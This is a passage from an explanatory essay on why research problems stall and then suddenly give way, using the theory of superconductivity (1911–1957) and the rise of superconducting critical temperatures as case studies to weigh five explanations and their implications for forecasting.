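# Why research problems stall for decades and then give way: superconductivity, other long-unsolved problems, and forecasting breakthroughs

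## What a stalled problem is and how a stall might be explained

Researchers sometimes fail at a technical problem for decades and then solve it, or get much closer, within a year or two. Superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance in certain very cold materials, went through this twice. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911, but nobody could explain it until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did. Researchers also looked for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but their record stayed at 23 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) from 1973 until 1986, when two physicists in Zurich beat it by 12 degrees. Laboratories in the United States, China, Japan and Europe passed 90 K within the first few months of 1987, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1987) on that year's Nobel Prize in Physics.

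Current in an ordinary wire loses energy as heat because the material resists its flow. Below a critical temperature (Tc), a superconductor carries direct current with no such loss, as the US Department of Energy explains in *DOE Explains...Superconductivity*. It also expels magnetic fields as it cools through Tc, which is why a magnet will float above it. This is called the Meissner effect, and it matters to theorists because zero resistance alone would not produce it. Tc matters to engineers because it determines which coolant they can use. Before 1986, superconductors needed liquid helium, which boils at about 4 K and is expensive and hard to handle. Some of the copper-oxide ceramics, or cuprates, discovered after 1986 work in liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 K. The 1957 theory, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, does not apply to most of these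 newer materials, and after forty years physicists still have no agreed explanation of the cuprates.

A stalled problem is a well-defined research goal that people keep working on for decades without reaching it, or without moving its main measure much. This definition excludes goals too vague for anyone to fail at and goals that everybody ignores. How much movement counts as "much" is a judgement. Superconductivity went thirteen years after 1973 without a new Tc record, which would hardly qualify as a stall by itself, but progress before then had also been slow. The record rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, or roughly 0.3 K a year. At that pace, the later rise to 90 K would have taken another two centuries.

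### Four kinds of goal, and the gap between solving and using

What a stall looks like from outside depends on what people are trying to do. When they want to explain a phenomenon, no single number tracks their progress. Schmalian (2010), in *Failed theories of superconductivity*, points out that in the 1930s and again in 1950, physicists had correct descriptions of how superconductors behave. They still lacked a theory that started from electrons and atoms, so whether the problem was half solved by then depends on what one wanted from an explanation. When the goal is a record, such as the highest Tc, anyone can plot progress year by year, but there is no end point. A theorem has the clearest end date, since a proof is either correct or not and seldom depends on new materials, but there is little to measure along the way.

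It is harder to say when the problem of building a working device has been solved, because people disagree about what counts as "working". Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, requires practical use. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford (2022) counts early light bulbs that burned out too quickly and early threshing machines that kept breaking down only as prototypes. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, dates an advance from its first demonstration. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that this first version is nearly always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to carry a message the length of a couple of tweets and failed completely after three weeks. The problem was solved with that cable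 by Korzekwa's standard but later by Crawford's, which makes the stall longer.

Wide use comes later still. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated that a technology took an average of 41 years after its invention to reach a country. The average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, though the recent ones have not existed long enough to show a 50-year lag. In 1987 the roboticist Rodney Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. Nearly four decades later he could hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco, where the leading operator has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people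 who switch from the time scale of research to that of deployment without noticing. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake and see an unsolved technical problem in a device that has sold poorly for years because of price, habit or infrastructure.

### Five explanations

A problem can stall because a prerequisite is missing. Without a particular theory, tool, material or data set, nobody can solve it, however able or well funded they are. Crawford's examples include electromagnetism for the light bulb, the internal combustion engine for the aeroplane and cheap steel girders for the skyscraper. During such a stall, capable people should fail at the same obstacle. The solution should come soon after the prerequisite and rely heavily on it, and perhaps several groups will find it at once.

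Powered flight fits this explanation well. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports on a study by the writer Brian Potter of how early many inventions could have appeared. Engines with enough power for their weight date from about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Superconductivity fits only in part. Schmalian says that attempts to explain it were hopeless before Heisenberg and Schrödinger formulated quantum mechanics in 1925–26, and *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* adds that Einstein, who tried, did not know of the Meissner effect either. But quantum mechanics was three decades old by 1957, so its absence accounts for only about 15 of the 46 years it took to explain superconductivity.

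Prerequisites are easy to find in hindsight. Crawford says he cannot immediately think of an invention gap that his model fails to explain. One reader commented on the essay that the model could explain any delay by pointing to social context and so did not seem falsifiable. The same objection applies to other kinds of prerequisites. To blame a missing prerequisite, one has to show that earlier attempts failed because they lacked it, and listing what the eventual solution used does not show that.

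Alternatively, researchers may have had everything they needed but searched in the wrong place. In that case, gains before the solution should be small and shrinking, and should come from a single family of approaches that most researchers agree is the sensible one. The solution should then come from outside that family, using methods that had been available for some time, and others should copy it quickly because they already have the equipment. The high-temperature superconductors discovered in 1986 seem to fit this pattern. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had given up on conventional alloys and had worked on oxides since 1983, and hundreds of laboratories joined in once they reported their result. One way to test this explanation is to ask whether a well-informed person could have done the same work ten years earlier, which would mean that nothing essential was missing.

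Too little effort is another explanation that would pass that check. The signs are few people working on the problem, long gaps between attempts and few serious failures on record, followed by a solution that arrives soon after money or people do and looks easy in retrospect. Effort depends on more than budgets. Crawford includes the size of the market, how fast researchers communicate, and taboo, since people in the 1600s still frowned on labour-saving devices. Some inventions on Potter's list came very late, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. These are natural candidates for neglect, although an invention can also come late because people searched in the wrong place. Neglect is a poor explanation for the stall in superconductivity theory, because Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman all tried and failed.

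Another possible explanation is hidden progress, which the usual measure of success does not show until it crosses a threshold. Someone who warms a block of ice from −20 °C and measures only the meltwater will record no progress for some time. In research, the main measure would stay flat while lesser ones improved, and a historian could later trace the steady gains that led to the solution. Korzekwa was often surprised to find such gains when he looked into apparent jumps. For instance, artificial light brightened slowly for a long period before the electrical discharge lamps of the 1930s, the intense argon flash of the early 1940s and the laser of 1960. However, he drew his cases mostly from candidates for sudden jumps, did not test the patterns he found statistically, and put the odds at roughly 50 per cent that at least one of those patterns is mostly wrong.

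The last explanation is chance. Each year there is about the same small probability that somebody will find the answer, and a long wait is bad luck. If so, nothing special should precede the solution, and people looking back should find no particular cause. A single case therefore can't confirm this explanation. Evidence for it can come only from the distribution of waiting times across many problems.

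Rapid improvement after a breakthrough does little to show which of the five explanations is right, though it is often the most striking part of the story. Brooks describes a "gold rush" in which new variations on an established idea arrive about every six months. We would expect such a rush whether the breakthrough came from crossing a threshold, moving to fresh territory, or a lucky find. The explanations can also apply one after another. In Crawford's own model, a partly random process of trial and error begins only when two gates, technical possibility and a market, are both open.

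### What each explanation implies for a forecast

The hazard rate is the chance that someone solves a problem in the next year, given that it is still unsolved. The same idea applies to a washing machine breaking down. The risk is higher in the first weeks because of manufacturing defects, stays low and fairly even for years, then rises as parts wear out. Engineers plot this as the "bathtub curve", which the professional body IEEE describes in *Failure Rate*. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$, as it roughly is in the middle years, the share of cases still surviving after $t$ years falls exponentially as $e^{-ht}$, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* explains. Half the cases have ended after $\ln 2 / h$ years.

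In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal fitted such a curve to conjectures that AI Impacts had collected from Wikipedia and got a half-life of 117 years. That corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6 per cent a year, or a 6 per cent chance of a proof in the coming decade. On this model, the chance is the same for a conjecture posed last year as for one open since 1800.

The other explanations imply hazard rates that move, and they direct a forecaster's attention to different things.

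| Explanation | Hazard rate during the stall | What a forecaster should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Near zero until the prerequisite arrives, then high | Progress on the prerequisite |
| Search in the wrong place | Low until some researchers leave the usual ground | The variety of approaches under trial |
| Too little effort | Rises and falls with people and money | Funding, staffing, changes in demand |
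| Hidden progress | Rising, though the headline measure is flat | Intermediate measures and the distance to the threshold |
| Steady chance | Constant | Waiting times for similar problems |

The significance of another ten years of failure therefore depends on why the problem has stalled. If the chance of a solution is the same each year, the outlook hasn't changed. If there has been hidden progress, the solution may be ten years closer. If people are searching in the wrong place, the failure is further evidence against that place, but this helps only if somebody acts on it. The effect of extra money also depends on the cause. It would shorten a stall caused by neglect, but not one caused by a missing prerequisite unless some of the money went to the prerequisite.

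A forecaster who cannot tell which explanation holds can fall back on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A commuter whose train has been late on one morning in five has a base rate of 20 per cent. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing a different one can change the answer a good deal. If it is snowing, the commuter would do better to count only snowy mornings, but there may have been only six of them. This trade-off is worse for research problems, because requiring a closer match leaves fewer past cases. Bergal suggests using mathematical conjectures as a guide to open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that the two are alike.

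A selection effect is a distortion caused by picking cases for the feature under study. For example, people who admire how solidly old houses were built are seeing only the ones that did not fall down. The bathtub curve provides another example. The failure rate drops in the early weeks because the weak machines leave the population, even if no individual machine becomes more reliable. Similarly, the rate at which a pool of research problems gets solved could fall if the easy ones are solved first.

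### What different kinds of evidence can show

Detailed case studies are the best evidence of mechanism. A historian can use papers, letters and dates to establish what people knew, what they tried and what finally made the difference. But case studies do not show how common each mechanism is, however many one reads. Estimating that requires data sets, which cover more cases in less detail. Potter used the AI model Claude to judge when each of 166 inventions first became possible, and the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes his finding that for most of them the gap between possibility and invention "is not particularly large". That is far more inventions than one historian could study closely, but every gap depends on Claude's judgement of the earliest possible date. Potter published the prompts and outputs, so others can at least check them.

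Neither kind of evidence settles whether anyone could have predicted the solution, which requires a record of what people forecast beforehand. An explanation of a stall can be right in retrospect but have been useless at the time. Korzekwa found that experts disagreed substantially right up to the moment of success; few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Timing is hard to predict even when the direction is clear. *Timing Technology*, an essay on technology forecasts, quotes a 2013 interview with Eric Jackson, who had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" before they suddenly did.

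All of this evidence leans towards stalls that ended, because people remember those. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were proved, and that especially hard ones may attract more notice, which would bias the half-life in opposite directions. Potter's set contains only things that people eventually invented, so the short gaps he found can't be used to estimate how many possible inventions nobody has made yet. A history of great breakthroughs will have a chapter on the 1957 theory of superconductivity, but probably none on the missing theory of the cuprates or on the goals that researchers gave up after thirty years without writing down why.

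## Case study: explaining superconductivity, 1911–1957

For twelve years after the discovery of superconductivity, only one laboratory could study it. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had liquefied helium in Leiden in 1908, after more than 25 years of work, and no other laboratory did so until 1923. In 1911 his student Gilles Holst was measuring the resistance of mercury as it cooled and found that it vanished at 4.2 K. Holst suspected a short circuit and searched for it, but the resistance returned whenever the helium bath warmed up (Goodstein and Goodstein, *Richard Feynman and the History of Superconductivity*, 2000). The First World War then halted helium research in Leiden until 1919, when the US Navy gave the laboratory 30 cubic metres of the gas.

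### Guesses before quantum mechanics

At the time, physicists pictured the electrons in a metal as a gas. A voltage makes the electrons drift, and they lose energy when they hit atoms. This picture did not explain why the collisions should stop at one particular temperature, so theorists looked for arrangements that let electrons through without collisions. J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron, proposed chains of electrically polarised atoms, with electrons stepping from one atom to the next. Fritz Haber proposed that electrons circle their atoms in orbits that touch, so that an electron can slip from one orbit to another.

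Einstein's version, published in 1922, had the advantage of making predictions. He reasoned that an atom's energy would change enormously if the atom took in an electron without passing one on at the same moment. The current therefore had to run along closed chains of atoms that all handed on their outer electrons together. Quantum rules fixed the speed of an electron in its orbit, so a chain had a minimum current, which Einstein put at between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ amperes. The speed would also differ between elements, so a chain that crossed from one metal into another should fail. Nobody in Leiden seems to have looked for the minimum current, according to *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922*. But Kamerlingh Onnes did send a current across a junction between lead and tin, and it flowed without resistance, as Einstein reported in a postscript to his paper.

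Theorists could learn little from the refutation. They did not yet understand conduction in ordinary metals, and ruling out one guess about atomic orbits did not suggest a better one.

### Quantum theories of a current that never stops

Quantum mechanics, formulated in 1925–26, soon explained ordinary electrical conduction. Felix Bloch worked out in 1928 how electrons move through a crystal, and physicists explained magnetism and the thermal properties of metals at about the same time. By 1933 Hans Bethe and Arnold Sommerfeld identified superconductivity as the only problem about solids that quantum theory had not yet solved, as Hoddeson recounts in *John Bardeen and the Theory of Superconductivity*.

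In 1932, Niels Bohr and Ralph Kronig independently suggested that the electrons freeze into a crystal, which slides through the metal as one rigid body. Atoms can deflect a single electron but not a whole crystal. But such a crystal should catch on the atoms and stick. Kronig relied on quantum fluctuations to keep it free, but Schmalian says he overestimated them. Bohr withdrew his paper at the proof stage after Bloch criticised it.

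Lev Landau saw a difficulty with any theory of perfect conduction. Just above Tc a metal still has resistance, so its electrons are still colliding with things, and he found it highly implausible that all those collisions would suddenly stop. He and Bloch each proposed that a superconductor is more like an iron magnet. Iron magnetises itself below a certain temperature because that lowers its energy, and a superconductor might start a current for the same reason. Landau wrote the free energy as

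$$F(j)=F(0)+\frac{a}{2}j^2+\frac{b}{4}j^4,$$

where $j$ is the current, $b$ is positive and $a$ changes sign at Tc. While $a$ is positive, the energy is lowest at zero current. When $a$ turns negative, the minimum moves to $j=\pm\sqrt{-a/b}$, and a current appears by itself.

Bloch then proved that this cannot happen. Suppose that the state of lowest energy does carry a current, so that its $N$ electrons have a total momentum $P$. Now give each electron a small push $\delta p$ in the opposite direction. Energies that depend on where the electrons are stay the same, and the kinetic energy changes by

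$$\Delta E=-\frac{P\,\delta p}{m}+\frac{N\,\delta p^2}{2m},$$

where $m$ is the electron's mass. For a small enough push, $\Delta E$ is negative, so the supposed lowest state was not the lowest after all. Bloch had disproved his own idea along with Landau's. He also announced, as a joke, a further theorem that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved, and his colleagues quoted it often. Léon Brillouin got round the serious theorem in 1933 by treating the current as a long-lived state above the lowest one, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill.

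### The Meissner effect

These theories all tried to explain a current that never dies away. Experimenters in Leiden had drawn a conclusion about magnetism from the same starting point. The magnetic field inside a perfect conductor cannot change, because any change would induce currents that cancel it. A metal that becomes superconducting in a magnetic field should therefore keep the field frozen inside. The Leiden group firmly believed this, and also saw that it would make thermodynamics useless, since the state of the metal would depend on its history.

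In 1933 Max von Laue suggested that Walther Meissner, in Berlin, find out whether the current in a superconductor runs along the surface or through the bulk. Robert Ochsenfeld tested this by using a small coil to measure the magnetic field between two tin cylinders. When he cooled the tin below Tc, the field between the cylinders rose, even with no current running through them, because the tin had expelled its field into the gap.

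A state that is the same however one reaches it is an equilibrium state. Cornelis Gorter and Hendrik Casimir gave strong evidence in 1934 that superconductivity is one, which ruled out Brillouin's long-lived current. The Meissner effect also gave theorists a new equation to aim for. In a perfect conductor, an electric field accelerates the electrons freely. Combining that with Faraday's law of induction gives

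$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\nabla\times\mathbf{j}+\frac{ne^2}{mc}\,\mathbf{B}\right)=0,$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ is the magnetic field, $n$ the density of electrons, $e$ their charge and $c$ the speed of light. The quantity in brackets can therefore never change, so whatever field was there at the start remains. In 1935 the brothers Fritz and Heinz London simply dropped the time derivative and set that quantity itself to zero:

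$$\nabla\times\mathbf{j}=-\frac{ne^2}{mc}\mathbf{B}.$$

Now the current depends on the field itself, and the field dies away within a short distance of the surface, as Meissner and Ochsenfeld's result required.

The Londons had fitted their equation to the phenomenon rather than deriving it from the behaviour of electrons. But Fritz London saw that the equation would follow if a magnetic field barely altered the quantum state that the electrons share. An energy gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb that state, would explain this rigidity.

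### Emigration, war and old ideas revived

Physicists took another 22 years to find the source of the gap, and for some of that time hardly anybody worked on the problem. The Londons were refugees from Nazi Germany, and Schmalian says that the sudden shift of research to Britain and the United States changed many physicists' priorities. John Bardeen began work on superconductivity at the University of Minnesota, where he taught from 1938. He tried to explain the gap by a slight distortion of the crystal that repeated about every million atoms, but his numbers were off by more than a factor of ten and he published only an abstract. In March 1941 he left for Washington to work on naval mines. After the war he turned to semiconductors and, with Walter Brattain, invented the transistor. He did not return to superconductivity until May 1950.

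Soon after the war, Werner Heisenberg tried to explain superconductivity by the electrical repulsion between electrons. He still treated perfect conduction as the primary fact and the expulsion of the field as secondary. He claimed to have derived the London equation, but his derivation works only if there is initially no field in the metal, which leaves out the case Meissner and Ochsenfeld had tested. Fritz London showed in 1948 that Heisenberg's theory could not produce superconductivity at all. That year Max Born and Kai Chia Cheng revived the idea of a spontaneous current, apparently unaware that Bloch's theorem still holds with the forces from the atoms included. London's own alternative relied on the exchange interaction, the quantum effect that makes iron magnetic. His proposal remained vague, and the exchange interaction is not what causes superconductivity in the materials known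 at the time. Europhysics News (1972) also lists a 1939 attempt by Heinrich Welker based on magnetic interactions.

All these theorists had to explain a very small energy difference. A metal lowers its energy by about 10⁻⁸ electronvolts per electron when it becomes superconducting, while the repulsion between electrons contributes about one electronvolt per electron. If they calculated the energy of each state and subtracted, an error of one part in 100 million in either result could hide the difference.

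### The isotope effect and a source of attraction

On 15 May 1950 Bernard Serin of Rutgers University telephoned Bardeen about an experiment with mercury isotopes, which have the same chemistry but nuclei of different mass. The atomic bomb programme had made separated isotopes available to physicists after the war. Serin's group found that lighter mercury had a higher Tc, and Emanuel Maxwell found the same independently at the National Bureau of Standards. Tc varied as one over the square root of the mass $M$, a difference of only 1 per cent, or 0.04 K, between pure mercury-198 and pure mercury-202. The frequency of a weight vibrating on a spring depends on its mass in the same way, and the mass of the nuclei should hardly matter unless they move. Bardeen noted the next day that interactions between the electrons and the crystal lattice must be important.

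Herbert Fröhlich had reached the same conclusion by another route. He had noticed that very good conductors such as copper and gold tend not to become superconductors. Lattice vibrations, or phonons, cause resistance by scattering electrons. Metals that conduct less well may be those in which electrons interact strongly with phonons, and Fröhlich suspected that this same interaction causes superconductivity. Historians disagree about whether he predicted the isotope effect. Hoddeson says he did, whereas Goodstein and Goodstein say his equations implied the effect but he realised this only when he read about the experiments. *Did Herbert Fröhlich predict or postdict the isotope effect in superconductors?* (2011) questions the usual belief that he worked without any experimental input. If he did work without it, the isotope experiments were not strictly a prerequisite for the right idea, though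 they persuaded people of it and brought Bardeen back to the problem.

Phonons can make electrons attract each other. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards its path, and they are so heavy that they are still drifting inwards after it has gone. The resulting excess of positive charge attracts another electron. In 1955 Bardeen and David Pines published a calculation that compared this attraction with the ordinary repulsion between electrons. They found that the attraction is stronger for electrons near the Fermi surface, the boundary between filled and empty states in a metal, if the electrons exchange little energy.

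Bardeen and Fröhlich had both published theories in 1950, but these dealt with the effect of phonons on each electron separately. That effect is nearly the same in a normal metal, so it cannot explain why a superconductor behaves differently, as Bardeen recalled in *Development of Concepts in Superconductivity* (1963). Both also used perturbation theory, which starts from a problem with a known solution and adds the new interaction as a series of corrections. The theorist Max Schafroth showed that no number of corrections would produce the Meissner effect. In 1953 Fröhlich solved a one-dimensional model and found an energy gap, but in three dimensions the gap is incomplete, and this theory gave no Meissner effect either. Experimenters have since found strong evidence of the sliding waves of charge that Fröhlich described, but in other materials.

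### From one pair of electrons to all of them

In 1955 Bardeen summed up the state of the theory on a slide. Assuming an energy gap could account for both the thermal and the magnetic behaviour of superconductors, and the isotope effect pointed to phonons. The slide had question marks between the phonons and the gap.

Bardeen, by then at the University of Illinois, asked a colleague in Princeton for someone trained in quantum field theory, the mathematics of systems with many interacting particles, and got Leon Cooper. In September 1956 Cooper solved a much simplified problem with just two electrons above a sea of filled states. He found that they bind into a pair however weak the attraction. This is surprising because two particles in empty space bind only if their attraction is strong enough. In a metal, other electrons already fill the lower states, and no two electrons can share a state,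 so the pair has fewer ways to separate.

A superconductor needs many electron pairs. Each pair is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ cm across, but if all the relevant electrons paired up, the pairs would be only about 10⁻⁶ cm apart. The space taken up by one pair would then contain the centres of between a thousand and a million others. This overlap rules out Schafroth's picture of electron pairs as separate molecules that move independently.

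The group was still stuck in November, when Bardeen won a Nobel Prize for the transistor. His student Robert Schrieffer asked whether to change his thesis topic, and Bardeen told him to give it another month or month and a half. At the end of January 1957 Schrieffer was travelling between two conferences around New York. On the subway he wrote down a guess at the quantum state of all the electrons:

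$$|\Psi\rangle=\prod_k\left(u_k+v_k\,c^\dagger_{k\uparrow}c^\dagger_{-k\downarrow}\right)|0\rangle .$$

Each value of $k$ stands for a pair of states with opposite momentum and opposite spin, and the $c^\dagger$ operators put an electron into each. The pair of states is full with probability $v_k^2$ and empty with probability $u_k^2$, and never half full. The formula does not specify which electron is paired with which, so the overlap no longer matters. Schrieffer calculated the energy that evening and the next morning and found it was lower than in the normal metal.

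Pines writes in *Richard Feynman and Condensed Matter Physics* that Schrieffer adapted the form of the expression from an approximate quantum state for the polaron, an electron that drags a distortion of the crystal along with it. Pines and two colleagues had found that state after Bardeen asked Pines in 1952 to study the polaron, which Bardeen thought might help with superconductivity.

Bardeen worked out the energy gap within days, and the three sent a letter to the *Physical Review* on 15 February. Their theory, called BCS after their initials, also resolves Landau's objection of 1933. Electrons in a superconductor keep scattering, but this does not change the momentum that all the pairs share, so the current continues. In the most striking early test, Charles Hebel and Charles Slichter, also at Illinois, found that as aluminium cools below Tc, its nuclei at first exchange energy with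 the electrons more than twice as fast as in the normal metal. Yet the absorption of ultrasound, which also depends on the electrons, drops abruptly at Tc. Older models could not explain both results. In the BCS theory, the contributions of paired electrons reinforce each other when nuclei exchange energy with them, but cancel when the metal absorbs ultrasound.

### The formula, and why Feynman could not reach it

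For weak attraction, the BCS theory gives the critical temperature as

$$kT_c\approx 1.13\,\hbar\omega\,e^{-1/NV}.$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $\hbar\omega$ is a typical phonon energy, $N$ is the number of electron states per unit of energy at the Fermi surface, and $V$ is the strength of the attraction. The isotope effect follows because $\omega$ varies as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

The exponential makes Tc extremely sensitive to $NV$. Physicists often express the phonon energy as a temperature, called the Debye temperature. In a metal with a Debye temperature of 300 K, Tc is about 2.3 K if $NV$ is 0.2 and about 12 K if $NV$ is 0.3. If a theorist calculates $NV$ as 0.2 to within 10 per cent, Tc could be anywhere between 1.3 K and 3.6 K. Lithium at ordinary pressure superconducts only below 0.0004 K, which would require an $NV$ of about 0.07 at the same Debye temperature.

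The theory therefore explained superconductors much better than it predicted them, although some physicists later took it to imply an upper limit on Tc. The experimenter Bernd Matthias repeatedly complained that it did not help predict which compounds would superconduct. *BCS theory of superconductivity* (2009) cites him in an attack on the whole theory. Most physicists accept the theory for conventional superconductors, but Matthias's complaint about prediction is fair even if they are right.

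Richard Feynman, who worked on superconductivity for much of the 1950s, failed because of the same exponential. He was a master of perturbation theory in quantum electrodynamics, where electrons interact through light in roughly the way they interact through phonons in a metal. At a conference in Seattle in September 1956, he described his attempt. He had the right model, a gas of electrons in a vibrating jelly of positive charge, and he tried to use it to explain the specific heat, the heat needed to warm the metal by one degree. Near absolute zero, the specific heat is proportional to temperature in a normal metal but falls off faster in a superconductor, which is a sign of the gap. Feynman calculated it "to enormous precision" and still found it proportional to temperature, as in a normal metal.

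To see why, write $x$ for $NV$ and try to expand $f(x)=e^{-1/x}$ in powers of $x$ around zero, as perturbation theory does:

$$f(x)=f(0)+f'(0)\,x+\frac{f''(0)}{2}x^2+\dots$$

As $x$ shrinks to zero from above, $e^{-1/x}$ goes to zero, so $f(0)=0$. The slope, $e^{-1/x}/x^2$, also goes to zero, because the exponential shrinks faster than any power of $x$. The same happens for every higher derivative, so every term in the series is zero. But at $x=0.2$ the function is 0.0067, enough to give the 2.3 K above. However many corrections Feynman added, he would still have found a normal metal. His student Michael Cohen suggested that perturbation theory might never reach the true lowest state, and Feynman came to agree. When Pines visited him for two weeks in December 1956, Feynman tried out new ideas on him at lunch nearly every day.

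### Which explanations of the stall fit

Before 1925, physicists lacked the quantum mechanics they needed to explain superconductivity. Einstein recognized this at the time, writing in 1922 that they knew too little about the quantum mechanics of composite systems to build a theory.

The eight years between the arrival of quantum mechanics and the discovery of the Meissner effect look more like a search in the wrong place. Ochsenfeld needed tin, liquid helium and a small coil to detect the effect. The Leiden group had all three and had known since 1913 that tin superconducts. They could probably have found the effect by the mid-1920s if anyone had doubted that a metal cooled in a magnetic field kept that field inside it once it became superconducting. An earlier discovery would not have produced a full theory, but it would have spared Bohr, Kronig and others some years of work on theories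 of perfect conductors.

The cause of the delay from 1933 to 1957 is harder to identify. War and emigration clearly slowed the work, and Bardeen was away from the problem for nine years. But London, Heisenberg and Born all worked on it in the late 1940s and made no progress, so more effort of the same kind might not have helped. Hoddeson thinks that physicists lacked adequate tools and evidence in the 1930s and produced both over the next two decades. Schrieffer's reliance on the polaron work supports this view, as does Bardeen's recruitment of people for the methods they knew.

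On the other hand, the decisive steps were not technically hard. Schrieffer found the algebra "very simple", and Cooper's calculation involves only two electrons and ordinary quantum mechanics. A good theorist in 1935 could probably have done it, but would have had no reason to think that two negatively charged electrons attract each other. So theorists in 1935 lacked a physical idea at least as much as a mathematical technique, and phonons did not become the obvious candidate for the cause of the attraction until 1950.

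Hidden progress describes the last seven years well. Superconductivity remained unexplained until 1957, but before then Bardeen could list which links in the explanation were in place and which one was missing. Chance probably determined the month of the discovery and perhaps who made it first. It is less likely to have determined the decade, because by 1956 Feynman and Bardeen's group were working on the same model and knew what they had to derive from it.

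### What an observer could have forecast

In May 1950 Bardeen and Fröhlich were both convinced that they were finally on the way to an explanation. They were right, but the explanation took seven more years. An outsider would have had trouble telling their confidence from Heisenberg's. In a lecture published in 1949, he had said that one could scarcely think of any mechanism but his own that would give such small energies. The isotope experiment was a better reason to believe Bardeen and Fröhlich, but it supported phonons as the cause and did not show how long the mathematics would take. By July 1951 Bardeen was admitting to a colleague that none of his methods worked.

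An observer in late 1956 had more evidence to use. Bardeen had just written in a review that the framework for a theory existed but that "some radically new ideas are required". Feynman told the Seattle conference that there were enough experiments and that theorists lacked only imagination. Cooper's result, published that autumn, supplied one of the ideas Bardeen had called for. Someone who considered only the 45 years of failure would have put the chance of a solution in 1957 at a few per cent at most, but a reader of Bardeen's review and Cooper's paper could reasonably have put it several times higher.

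Even the people closest to the work disagreed about how near they were to a solution. Schrieffer was ready to give up in November, and the answer came about a month after the month and a half that Bardeen had allowed. Hoddeson's account of the exchange comes from an interview Schrieffer gave in 1974, long after the problem was solved. Fröhlich had been as hopeful as Bardeen in 1950, but his 1953 theory produced an energy gap without superconductivity.

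## Case study: the search for warmer superconductors, 1911–2026

With no guidance from BCS theory on which materials to try, experimenters raised the critical temperature slowly after 1957, mostly through trial and error. Between 1986 and 1993, they raised it by 110 K. The table below draws on AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* and the history in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 atmospheres.

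| Year | Material | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ambient |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | Ambient |
| 1954 | Niobium–tin | 18 K | Ambient |
| 1973 | Niobium–germanium | 23 K | Ambient |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 K | Ambient |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 K | Ambient |
| 1993 | Mercury cuprate (Hg1223) | 133 K | Ambient |
| 1994 | Hg1223 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
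| 2015 | Sulfur hydride | 203 K | Above 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | Up to 260 K | 190 GPa |
| 2026 | Hg1223 after a pressure quench | 151 K | Ambient |

The entries for 1986 and 2026 give the temperature at which resistance starts to drop steeply. Resistance reaches zero at a lower temperature, only about 10 K in the 1986 material.

### Matthias's rules

Bernd Matthias, who worked at Bell Laboratories and the University of California, was a leading discoverer of superconductors for three decades until his death in 1980 (Geballe and Hulm, *Bernd Theodor Matthias*, 1996). He used patterns in the data to guide his search. In *The search for high-temperature superconductors* (1971), Matthias reported that Tc depends mainly on the average number of valence electrons per atom. In solid solutions of metals, it peaks at about 4.7 and again at about 6.5. He also noted that every known compound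 with a Tc above 12 K had one of three crystal structures, all cubic. The sensible course was therefore to make more cubic compounds with the right electron count.

Matthias expected modest gains. Elements alone could reach a little over 12 K and compounds of two elements about 18 K, and a third element had added another 3 K. He thought further elements would add a degree or two to the best material then known. Other improvements might make 25 to 30 K possible, but room-temperature superconductivity was "pure science fiction". His forecast was good for the materials he had in mind. The record rose from 21 K to 23 K two years later and then stopped rising. Every record in the table from 1941 to 1973 belongs to a niobium compound.

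Physicists now repeat a blunter version of Matthias's rules in lectures, in which searchers should stay away from oxides, magnetism and theorists. The 1971 article contains rude remarks about theorists but no rule against oxides. Such a rule was hardly necessary, since anyone looking for cubic metallic compounds would not start with ceramics. Even so, chemists found an oxide with a Tc of 13 K in 1973 and another in 1975, and the second led to more work in the United States and Japan. But 13 K was ten degrees short of the record, and attempts to raise the Tc failed because the compound turned into an insulator.

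### Who set the ceiling

With a Debye temperature of 300 K and an $NV$ of 0.5, the BCS formula gives a Tc of 46 K, which is above the limit of about 30 K that popular accounts often attribute to BCS theory. AI Impacts quotes a University of Cambridge teaching page for this limit. The formula contains no such limit, and deriving one requires a further assumption about how strong the attraction between electrons can become.

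William McMillan of Bell Laboratories made such an assumption in 1968. He had extended the theory to stronger attraction, which he measured by a coupling constant $\lambda$. If we leave out the repulsion between electrons and round off a constant, his equation becomes

$$T_c\propto\omega\,e^{-(1+\lambda)/\lambda},$$

where $\omega$ is a typical frequency of the lattice vibrations. McMillan took the product $\lambda\omega^2$ to be roughly the same for all materials of one class. A softer crystal then has stronger coupling but vibrates more slowly. Substituting $\omega\propto 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ gives

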